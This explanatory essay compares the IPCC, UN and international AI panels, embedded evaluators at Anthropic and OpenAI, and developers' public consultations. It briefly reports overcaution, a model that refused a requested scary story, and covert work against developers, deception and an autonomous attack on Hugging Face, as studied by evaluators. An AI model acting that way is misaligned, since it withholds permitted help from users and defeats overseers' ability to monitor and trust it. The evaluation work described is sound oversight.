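The IPCC's most damaging mistake was in a chapter that governments had accepted without discussing it line by line. The 2007 report on impacts gave a "very high" chance that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The glaciers are too thick to melt that fast. The authors had taken the date from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Reviewers queried the passage before publication, but the authors left it in.

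The IPCC made things worse by being slow to admit the error. When a paper from India's environment ministry found no such rapid melting, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". In January 2010, the IPCC conceded that the claim was unfounded. Pachauri and the UN secretary-general then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked.

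The review committee, chaired by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported in August 2010. It found that the assessment process had been successful overall but that the IPCC's management had not kept up with the growth in its work or in public scrutiny. It recommended:

- an executive committee to act between the full meetings, with some members from outside the IPCC
- a policy on conflicts of interest, which the IPCC did not have
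- a stronger role for review editors, so that authors gave proper answers to the most important comments
- clearer rules on sources that had not been through peer review
- written comments from governments before an approval session, to save time in the meeting.

The IPCC adopted most of this over the next two years. It created the executive committee but filled it with its own leaders. It wrote a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors, and ruled that newspapers and magazines are not normally valid sources. The IPCC's Kampala decisions (2011) also revised the rules on expert review and on approval sessions.

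These reforms were meant to improve the IPCC's credibility, and there has been no comparable scandal since. They did not change the consensus requirement. The committee had been asked about errors, and consensus had not caused the glacier error. Consensus approval might even have caught the claim if it had been in the summary, because delegates from India or Nepal would have had a reason to ask where the date came from.

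### Whose knowledge counts

The IPCC gives the public no direct representation. It holds no lay panels, and a citizen who wants to influence a report has to go through a government or an observer organisation, or register as an expert reviewer. The link between experts and lay people is therefore only as good as each government's link with its own population. An Indigenous community whose government neglects it is in much the same position as Black farmers were under segregated agricultural extension.

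Observers have less influence than they once did. At the first approval session, in 1990, environmental groups and the oil and coal industries could propose changes to the wording. During the second assessment, a co-chair asked observers to leave the discussion to governments. This excluded lobbyists with money at stake from the discussion, but also the only people in the room who might have spoken for the public independently of a government. Observer status is not hard to get. In March 2026 the IPCC admitted 20 more organisations, including the California Institute of Technology and a world association of local governments, bringing the total to 283.

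Affected people have sometimes used their governments to change what the IPCC studies. Small island states campaigned for years for a limit of 1.5°C, because a warmer world could put much of their land under water. Few scientists had studied that limit before the Paris Agreement included it in 2015. Governments then invited the IPCC to report on it, and researchers produced the studies that the report needed. Members of a consensus conference can rarely change the question in this way, but the islanders acted through sovereign states with votes in a treaty body.

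Critics also object to who writes the reports. Hughes calculates that 60% of the authors who drafted summaries in the fifth and sixth assessments came from 14 countries. The United States, Germany and Britain together supplied 34%. Leaders look for summary authors who can explain the science to delegates confidently, usually in English, and governments that can pay for their scientists' time have an advantage. Hughes argues that developing countries use approval sessions to contest an account of climate change written by scientists from richer countries. On this view, governments in the Berlin dispute were partly correcting an imbalance at the writing stage by deleting text, the only tool they had.

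The choice of sources favours the same countries. Authors work mainly from peer-reviewed literature. If a herder in northern Kenya has noticed over 40 years that the rains arrive later, the observation reaches the IPCC only if a researcher records it and a journal publishes it in time. Places with few researchers therefore supply little evidence about themselves. Dropping the requirement would still be a mistake, because peer review protects against claims like the one about the glaciers. At the March 2026 session in Bangkok, Brazil, Samoa and others asked the IPCC to reconsider how it treats Indigenous and local knowledge, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), a report from inside the closed meeting. Governments could not agree on how to review the rules, so they postponed the review.

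### Six sessions without a timetable

Governments settled the timetable of each of the first six assessments within two years of starting work. They began the seventh in July 2023 and still have not agreed when its three main reports should appear. They failed to agree in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima and Bangkok, and again in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025) reports that once-routine business had also become controversial by the Lima session.

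The dispute is about the second global stocktake. Its technical phase ends in June 2028, and governments draw their political conclusions at a UN conference that November. Four options were left when the Addis Ababa session ended, as Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, reports for the Third World Network, a group of campaigning organisations:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation | Ready by November 2028 |
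|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

*IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that many developed countries, the small island states and the group of least developed countries want all three reports in 2028. They argue that the stocktake will guide the next round of national climate targets, and that a report on how to cut emissions is much less useful after governments have drawn their conclusions. On the four tests, a late report may be just as credible but will be less salient. Hare adds that weaker sources will take the place of any missing IPCC reports.

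Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, China and Kenya have resisted the faster schedule. India says it is concerned about whether scientists from developing countries can take part properly. A ministry with two climate specialists cannot review several long drafts in a row, or at once, as easily as a ministry with 50. Patricia Nying'uro, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, says that researchers in developing countries need more time to do and publish their studies before the cut-off date. India and Saudi Arabia also argue that the IPCC serves broader purposes than the stocktake. The stocktake happens every five years and an assessment usually takes longer, so even rushing the seventh assessment would not solve the problem for the eighth.

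Option 1, the faster schedule, is tight by recent standards but has a precedent. It would take just over five years from the start of the cycle to the mitigation report, while option 3 would take six. According to a table in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff, the fourth assessment took about five years, the fifth took six, and the sixth, which the pandemic delayed, took six and a half. Supporters of option 1 point out that this cycle has fewer special reports to produce, but the IPCC did not select authors until August 2025, which leaves them about three years.

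Even option 1 would be late for the stocktake. Matti Goldberg, a former UN climate official, says the reports ought to be available when the stocktake starts collecting information, which was due in November 2026. None of the four options delivers the impacts or mitigation report before the technical phase ends, so the two sides are arguing over whether those reports will influence the final political stage.

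Countries that export oil have an obvious interest in delay. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction" but that some of the concerns about inclusion are legitimate. That seems right. Kenya gains little from weaker climate action, and African governments do have trouble taking part. But the small island states and least developed countries have some of the smallest ministries, and as groups they want the reports sooner. This counts against the claim that the faster schedule mainly suits rich countries.

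Because the IPCC decides by consensus, nobody has to count the countries on each side. In Bangkok, where 106 members were represented, several European governments wanted the official records to name the countries that took each position. Saudi Arabia opposed counting speakers for and against a proposal, and wanted every decision, even on procedure, to require consensus. India said the numbers did not matter because the IPCC works by consensus. Members could not agree on the minutes of the previous three sessions.

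### A shrinking trust fund

The IPCC's annual budget is only about $9 million, a fifth of the US Office of Technology Assessment's last budget in today's money, because its authors are unpaid. The money comes from voluntary contributions, and the United States used to be a major donor. In February 2025, the Taipei Times (2025) noted reports that the United States would send no delegation to the session in Hangzhou, and none came. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from the IPCC and dozens of other international organisations.

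The loss of US money left a gap of about $2 million, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. Other countries' contributions have been uneven, and the trust fund has lost roughly 30% of its value in recent years. The IPCC has covered the shortfall from its reserves. Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who studies the IPCC, points out that five or six countries could fill the US gap for less than half a million dollars each, but he thinks the shortfall reflects a wider loss of commitment to global climate agreements.

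The scientific side has held up better. About 50 US scientists are still writing or reviewing reports. The IPCC lets observer organisations nominate authors, a rule meant to widen the pool of experts. The rule has also protected the IPCC against the loss of a government, because US universities were able to nominate authors when the US government did not.

By December 2026, the timetable dispute had spread to the budget, and the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, was calling the situation "existential". In the spring he had said he had no "existential angst" about money. Governments had until then agreed the work one year at a time, but from 2027 the rival timetables require different meetings in different months, so approving a budget for one set of meetings would have meant choosing a timetable. In Addis Ababa, governments could agree on neither the timetable nor the budget, and Skea suspended the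 session. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reported in November that scientists working on the reports had warned of the consequences in an open letter.

The session resumed online on 1 December. More than 30 African countries had written beforehand to warn of unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) that fewer than ten had been able to take part. Early on 4 December, governments agreed a partial budget for 2027, which Skea described as a "severe compromise", and deferred the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that it could continue work on all its planned reports. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science group, called the announcement "misleading"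 because the work would continue only "under very difficult conditions".

Fabrice Lambert, a delegate from Chile, explained that without a budget, the rules would have barred the IPCC's staff from spending the money they already had on day-to-day work or meetings of authors. Like agricultural extension, the IPCC has many funders, but its funders have to agree on a budget before it can spend what any of them gives.

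## Expert panels and outside evaluators that report on frontier AI

Most of what outsiders know about frontier AI comes from the companies that build it. A developer chooses which tests to run on a new model and which results to publish. Two kinds of bodies now provide more independent information. Expert panels summarise published AI research for governments, much as the IPCC does for climate change. They can write what they like but see little confidential information. Outside evaluators work inside a developer, with its permission, and report on what they find. They see much more than the panels do, but the developer can keep some of that information out of their reports.

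### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. According to the panel, governments had promised it the year before in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must declare conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General nominated them from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The US delegation said the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

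The panel reviews existing research and reports once a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses. Between reports, it can publish short briefs on particular themes. These receive less scientific scrutiny. Governments do not approve any of the text.

Governments disagreed about how independent of them the UN's AI panel should be. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes the negotiations in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to have a loose supervisory link to the panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

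Both sides agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies, which fund much of the research it will review. But four of its 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms. They understand frontier models in a way that few academics can, although they must keep their employers' secrets and so may not be able to share data. They are too few to outvote the other members, but the others may defer to them on questions in which their employers have an interest.

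The resolution also left the panel's rules of procedure open because governments could not agree on detailed ones. The IPCC's member governments adopt its rules, whereas the UN panel's experts have to work out for themselves how to review drafts and settle disagreements. This gives them flexibility, but a government that dislikes a finding can attack the procedure behind it, and the panel cannot reply that that government agreed to the rules. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy only after the glacier error had damaged its reputation. The UN panel would do better to adopt detailed rules before its first serious mistake.

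The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, five days before a UN meeting of governments on AI. The report covers seven areas, from trends in AI science to the economy, human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The summary came out in all six official UN languages, but the full text came out only in English and French. The next annual report is due in time for a second meeting in May 2027.

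### The International AI Safety Report

An older panel already did similar work. In November 2023, governments at the Bletchley Park summit in England backed a joint scientific review of the most capable AI systems. The British government appointed Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead it. Its first full International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, each with about 100 contributing experts.

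| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | The chair picks the writers |
| What governments can do to the text | Nothing | Nominees of about 30 countries comment on drafts but cannot veto anything |
| What companies can do | Four members work for technology firms | Company staff comment on drafts, and the writers decide what to change |
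| Subject | Benefits, risks and social effects of all non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI |
| Timing | Annual report, with briefs in between | Roughly annual report, with shorter updates in between |
| Who provides the staff | UN agencies | The UK's AI Security Institute |

The UN panel has a broader claim to legitimacy because the General Assembly voted on its members. Every country therefore had a say, including many with no AI industry and no seat on the advisory group for the International AI Safety Report. That report has a narrower subject, so it can treat each risk in more depth. It also depends more heavily on one country, because the British government pays for its staff and could stop if it lost interest.

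The two bodies have separate origins but are not fully independent, because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The overlap reduces duplicated effort, but it also makes agreement between the panels weaker confirmation than it would be if different scientists led them.

### Writing without government approval

Publishing without government approval saves time. The UN panel published its preliminary report about four months after its first meeting, far sooner than the IPCC could finish an assessment. Skipping approval also prevents governments from deleting findings, as they did with the emissions figures in Berlin. The United States backed the first International AI Safety Report but declined to back the second, which was published anyway. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, the United States, where most leading developers are based, could have blocked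 it.

The drawback of reporting without government approval is that no government has committed itself to the findings. A minister who dislikes the UN panel's warning about safeguards can dismiss it as the view of 40 individuals. The IPCC's member governments have less freedom to do this because they approve its summaries line by line. For frontier AI, speed matters enough to justify the drawback. As a compromise, the panel could invite written comments from governments and publish them with its replies, as the IPCC does with its drafts. That would put each government's objections on record without giving it a veto.

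Neither panel can make a developer reveal anything. As a result, the scientific evidence policymakers need to govern AI may not be clear until it is too late to act, a problem the UN panel describes. Some of that evidence exists earlier, in developers' internal tests and their records of how models behave during training. A panel that reviews published research will see it only if the developer releases it.

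### METR's access at Anthropic

Outside evaluators have tested frontier models for several years, usually just before release. In February and March 2026, METR, a US nonprofit, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine the risks from AI agents working inside those companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

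Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, argues for embedding outside evaluators within AI developers in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the model could do serious damage before then. Safety also depends on things that no test of the model can measure, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose early in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

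After details of that attack came out, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised closer outside scrutiny, and Anthropic acted first. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Its solution is to show the information to evaluators and let them publish their reasoning and conclusions. It says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

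Six METR staff now have what Anthropic calls employee-like access, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions. Two other evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it partners with the company to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so it would have something to lose from a damning report.

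METR's first major assessment under the new arrangement estimated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, holding about 15 interviews and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

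METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of Anthropic's acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this very uncertain.

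METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take part of the assessment on trust. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

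An earlier review shows that heavy redaction can be a sign of better access for reviewers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the METR reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so their review contained less to hide. Anthropic redacted heavily only once METR could see sensitive research data. The new terms therefore gave METR better grounds for its conclusions but left readers less able to check them, so the result's credibility depends more on METR's reputation.

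METR has so far been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that a recent model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but said the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected the company to revise the public report in response. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

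### The four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 that evaluators would have "employee-like access" there too. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with its own task: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and examining whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce is checking whether OpenAI's internal tests are good enough to detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds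 Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work, although he welcomes the programme and considers all four good choices.

The published terms show how the arrangements differ:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people; eleven weeks for the first assessment | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
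| What they may see | Employee-like access to internal systems | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs |
| What the company may remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto for Anthropic | Nothing from conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

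Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about these limits, stating that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and a workspace.

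The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Apollo argued for working inside developers on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise before release, and the ban stops Transluce from writing about models at that stage. Transluce can send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. The committee can also hear disputes over access and redactions. It has some power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit commitments. But the committee belongs to the organisation the evaluators are assessing, and the public learned of the two requests through a lawsuit.

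OpenAI can also delay a report, because its principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A short delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that the company's tests are weak. Nobody can exploit such a finding in the same way, and it may matter most to people deciding whether to use a new model.

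NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees are useful because "they tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

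Both companies give evaluators access voluntarily, so either can let an arrangement lapse. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce have fixed terms. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

### Three dismissals and the limits on talking to evaluators

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

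The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts partly overlap, because someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still tell it more than company rules allow. Only someone who has seen the messages and the rules can say whether that happened here or whether it deserved dismissal. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, cites the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps whistleblowers at AI companies, so he has relevant experience but is also on one side of the argument.

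The dispute matters for outside evaluation even if OpenAI is right about the facts. An employee who is unsure where the limit is, and has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, has a strong reason to say nothing. The terms that OpenAI announced five weeks later make the limit clearer, but an employee without advance approval still cannot raise a concern with Apollo without OpenAI finding out who raised it. If such an employee wants to tell Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the two can have a substantive conversation.

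If employees do talk, Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, such as from the monitoring system's records. The rule is defensible because an engineer may be mistaken, and a company will find it hard to disown a statement it has formally confirmed. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. But the rule protects the report's accuracy better than it protects the engineer. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved, which helps only if the assessors already know whom to ask for.

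### Government AI institutes

Governments also have their own evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They also try to get past the models' safeguards. Their staff can draw on classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, which nonprofits usually cannot access.

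This work can lead to quick fixes. In 2025, the US centre tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. Together they could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

Neither institute has a legal right to examine a model. Both work under voluntary agreements, so developers decide what to share and when, as they do with METR and Apollo. Bills now before the US Congress would change this. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, evaluate the models itself, and, since August 2026, fine companies that refuse.

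A government institute answers to ministers, who can narrow its work. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on serious risks to security and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Someone who suspects that an AI system rejected her job application because of her race will get little help from the institute.

### Who can hold these bodies to account

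The inside evaluators have only half of dual accountability, because developers have power over them that governments and the public lack. A developer controls their access and can replace an evaluator it dislikes. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but each company chose its own.

Evaluators have some leverage. A developer that lets them in wants outsiders to believe its safety claims, and an evaluator can make those claims less credible by publicly criticising the terms of access or by leaving. METR and Transluce already publish, at least in outline, what a company redacts or refuses to show them. This leverage lasts only while the developer cares about its reputation and the evaluator could survive losing access. Access matters more here than free computing and office space, because an organisation that exists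 to study frontier models can do little of its work without access to them.

Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom US regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank cannot send them away or edit their findings. Even so, they can grow too close to the people they supervise. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and in 2009 he found that its examiners had become too deferential to the banks. AI evaluators face the same pressure without the legal authority, and developers offer tempting jobs. OpenAI's protocols address that temptation with conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

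The UN panel has a different weakness. Developers lose nothing if they withhold information from it, and it has nothing to offer them for sharing. The panel does have to satisfy governments and researchers, because the General Assembly can replace its members when their terms end and other scientists can criticise its reports.

Affected publics take part in these relationships only as readers. Publishing the reports still has some value. According to NPR, METR's assessment of Anthropic alarmed people in the field and contributed to calls for new regulation. Legislators can use such reports in hearings, and journalists can ask the company about the findings. But nobody outside the developers and evaluators had a formal part in deciding what the assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI would cover. Most of the assessments concern models that deceive, escape control, or speed up AI research. These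 risks are serious for everyone, but an illustrator losing commissions would have asked about something else first.

The UN panel covers more of those concerns, including jobs, culture and child safety, and plans consultations. But it has no lay members, and a parent worried about a chatbot would normally have to find a researcher who has published on the subject before the panel could consider the evidence. Some of Transluce's other work is closer to that parent's concern, including research on child safety and investigations of particular incidents. Its task at OpenAI, however, is to review the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour in models, and parents had no part in choosing it.

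## Public consultations run by AI developers

Since 2022, several AI developers have asked members of the public how their products should behave. Usually the company or a partner puts questions to a thousand people or more, and the company decides what to do with the answers. The traceable effects on released products have been small. Anthropic added one principle about disability to the rules it used to train Claude 3. After surveying people in 19 countries, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to reword some of its rules for ChatGPT, but held back two other changes that many respondents wanted.

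### Meta's forums and OpenAI's grants

Meta ran an early large consultation in 2022 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reports that nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. In forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, participants discussed how open chatbots should be with users, how they should handle cultural differences, and how long companies should keep people's data.

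*Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) describes the method from an organiser's perspective, as Siu is associate director of the Stanford lab. The forums recruit representative samples in several countries. Participants read briefing material, deliberate in small groups and question experts and policymakers. The main message from the two AI forums was that people accept many uses of chatbots as long as users are properly informed. Neither Siu nor Landemore names anything Meta changed as a result, and such a general conclusion would be hard to trace in any product.

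OpenAI began in 2023 by paying outsiders to design consultations. Nearly 1,000 applicants competed for grants, and ten teams received them to build prototypes. Landemore, a political theorist who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. The programme did lead OpenAI to form a Collective Alignment team. OODA Loop reported that the team would build a system for collecting public input and "encoding" it into products.

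### From a comment to a trained model

Anthropic's experiment of 2023 went further, because it trained a model on what people had said. Anthropic uses a method called Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles, the constitution, guides part of the training. Its staff had compiled the list themselves, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, they produced a second list from public input. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, document the work well enough to follow one principle, on disability, the whole way:

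1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. It could not balance the sample by race. Everyone had to have read about generative AI and discussed it recently, because trials without this filter had attracted spam.
2. Participants went to a website, Polis, and voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes.
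3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", for instance, because the model had no means of doing so. Three of the remaining statements asked for AI to be accessible to disabled people or understanding of them.
4. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and scored each statement by its support in both.
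5. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they counted in Anthropic's own constitution.
6. They merged the three disability statements and turned them into an instruction to choose the response "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". It became number 14 of 75 principles.
7. During training, the model wrote pairs of responses, an AI judge picked the one that better fitted a principle, and the model learned to favour responses like the winners. The team trained an otherwise identical model on Anthropic's 58 principles for comparison.

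The score in step 4 protects minorities better than a simple vote. For a statement *s* and groups *A* and *B*, it is the product of two probabilities:

score(*s*) = P(agree | *A*, *s*) × P(agree | *B*, *s*)

The cut-off was 0.723. If everyone in one group agreed with a statement, it still needed about 72% support in the other. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. A statement with 95% support in a large group and 50% in a small one would score only 0.475, even though a large majority of all participants supported it.

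The two models performed almost identically on most tests:

| Test | Trained on the public's principles | Trained on Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, as judged by human raters | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as judged by human raters | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

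The raters' scores are in Elo points, which come from chess. A gap of 22 points means raters would prefer one model only about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe the last row as a small advantage for Anthropic's principles, but they label it "harmfulness" in their table, which would reverse the result.

The models differed most clearly in social bias. In the test, BBQ, a model answers questions about texts that give too little information to settle them, such as which of two people is worse at a task when the only detail is that one of them is disabled. A biased model chooses the answer that fits the stereotype. The public's model was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, with a comparatively large improvement for disability.

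Principle 14 may explain that improvement, as Huang and colleagues suggest, but the team replaced the whole constitution at once, so other changes could have contributed. Bias also fell on dimensions that this principle, which concerns disability, did not cover. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity, which may have made the model more likely to answer that it could not tell. To isolate the effect of principle 14, Anthropic would have had to train a third model without it.

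One public principle favoured the response that was "least scary", and the model trained on it refused to tell a scary story when a user asked for one. The model's answers also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Participants had asked for neutrality, and Huang and colleagues think the match was weaker because the model more often declined to give an opinion.

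Participants mostly voted the same way, with the shares agreeing and disagreeing 75 percentage points apart on the median statement. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that public input could transcend partisan divides. That seems optimistic, because few people would vote against a chatbot with "the most good qualities". When participants faced a real conflict, such as whether AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, neither side's statement made the list. The method identifies shared views and leaves disputed questions to the developer. Participants also could not discuss the statements with each other.

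### What reached Claude

Anthropic used one of the 75 public principles in a product. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, published with the models in March 2024, reports that Anthropic added a principle on disability from the public exercise and kept most of its existing list. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the two lists together and estimates that they overlap by about half. That leaves several dozen public principles with no close match in Anthropic's list, of which Anthropic adopted one. The Claude 3 document gives no reason for leaving out the others, such as those asking for balanced information on all sides of a question.

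According to Landemore, Claude's current constitution did not draw on public input. She says a small internal team at Anthropic wrote it, with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts. Anthropic published it in January 2026 to replace its list of separate principles with a longer explanation of how Claude should behave and why. Landemore campaigns for public consultation and so has reason to stress its absence, but she credits Anthropic for its 2023 experiment, which showed that the company could train a model on the public's principles.

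### OpenAI's survey of 2025

The Model Spec is OpenAI's set of rules for its models. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the models' behaviour and proposed rules. *Collective alignment*, which OpenAI published that August, reports a fuller consultation.

About 1,000 people from 19 countries took part in OpenAI's consultation. A third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant saw between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, with four possible responses to each, then ranked the responses and explained the ranking. Ranking specific responses avoids a weakness of Anthropic's method, in which people voted on general principles, since two people can both vote for "balanced" answers and disagree about what a balanced answer looks like.

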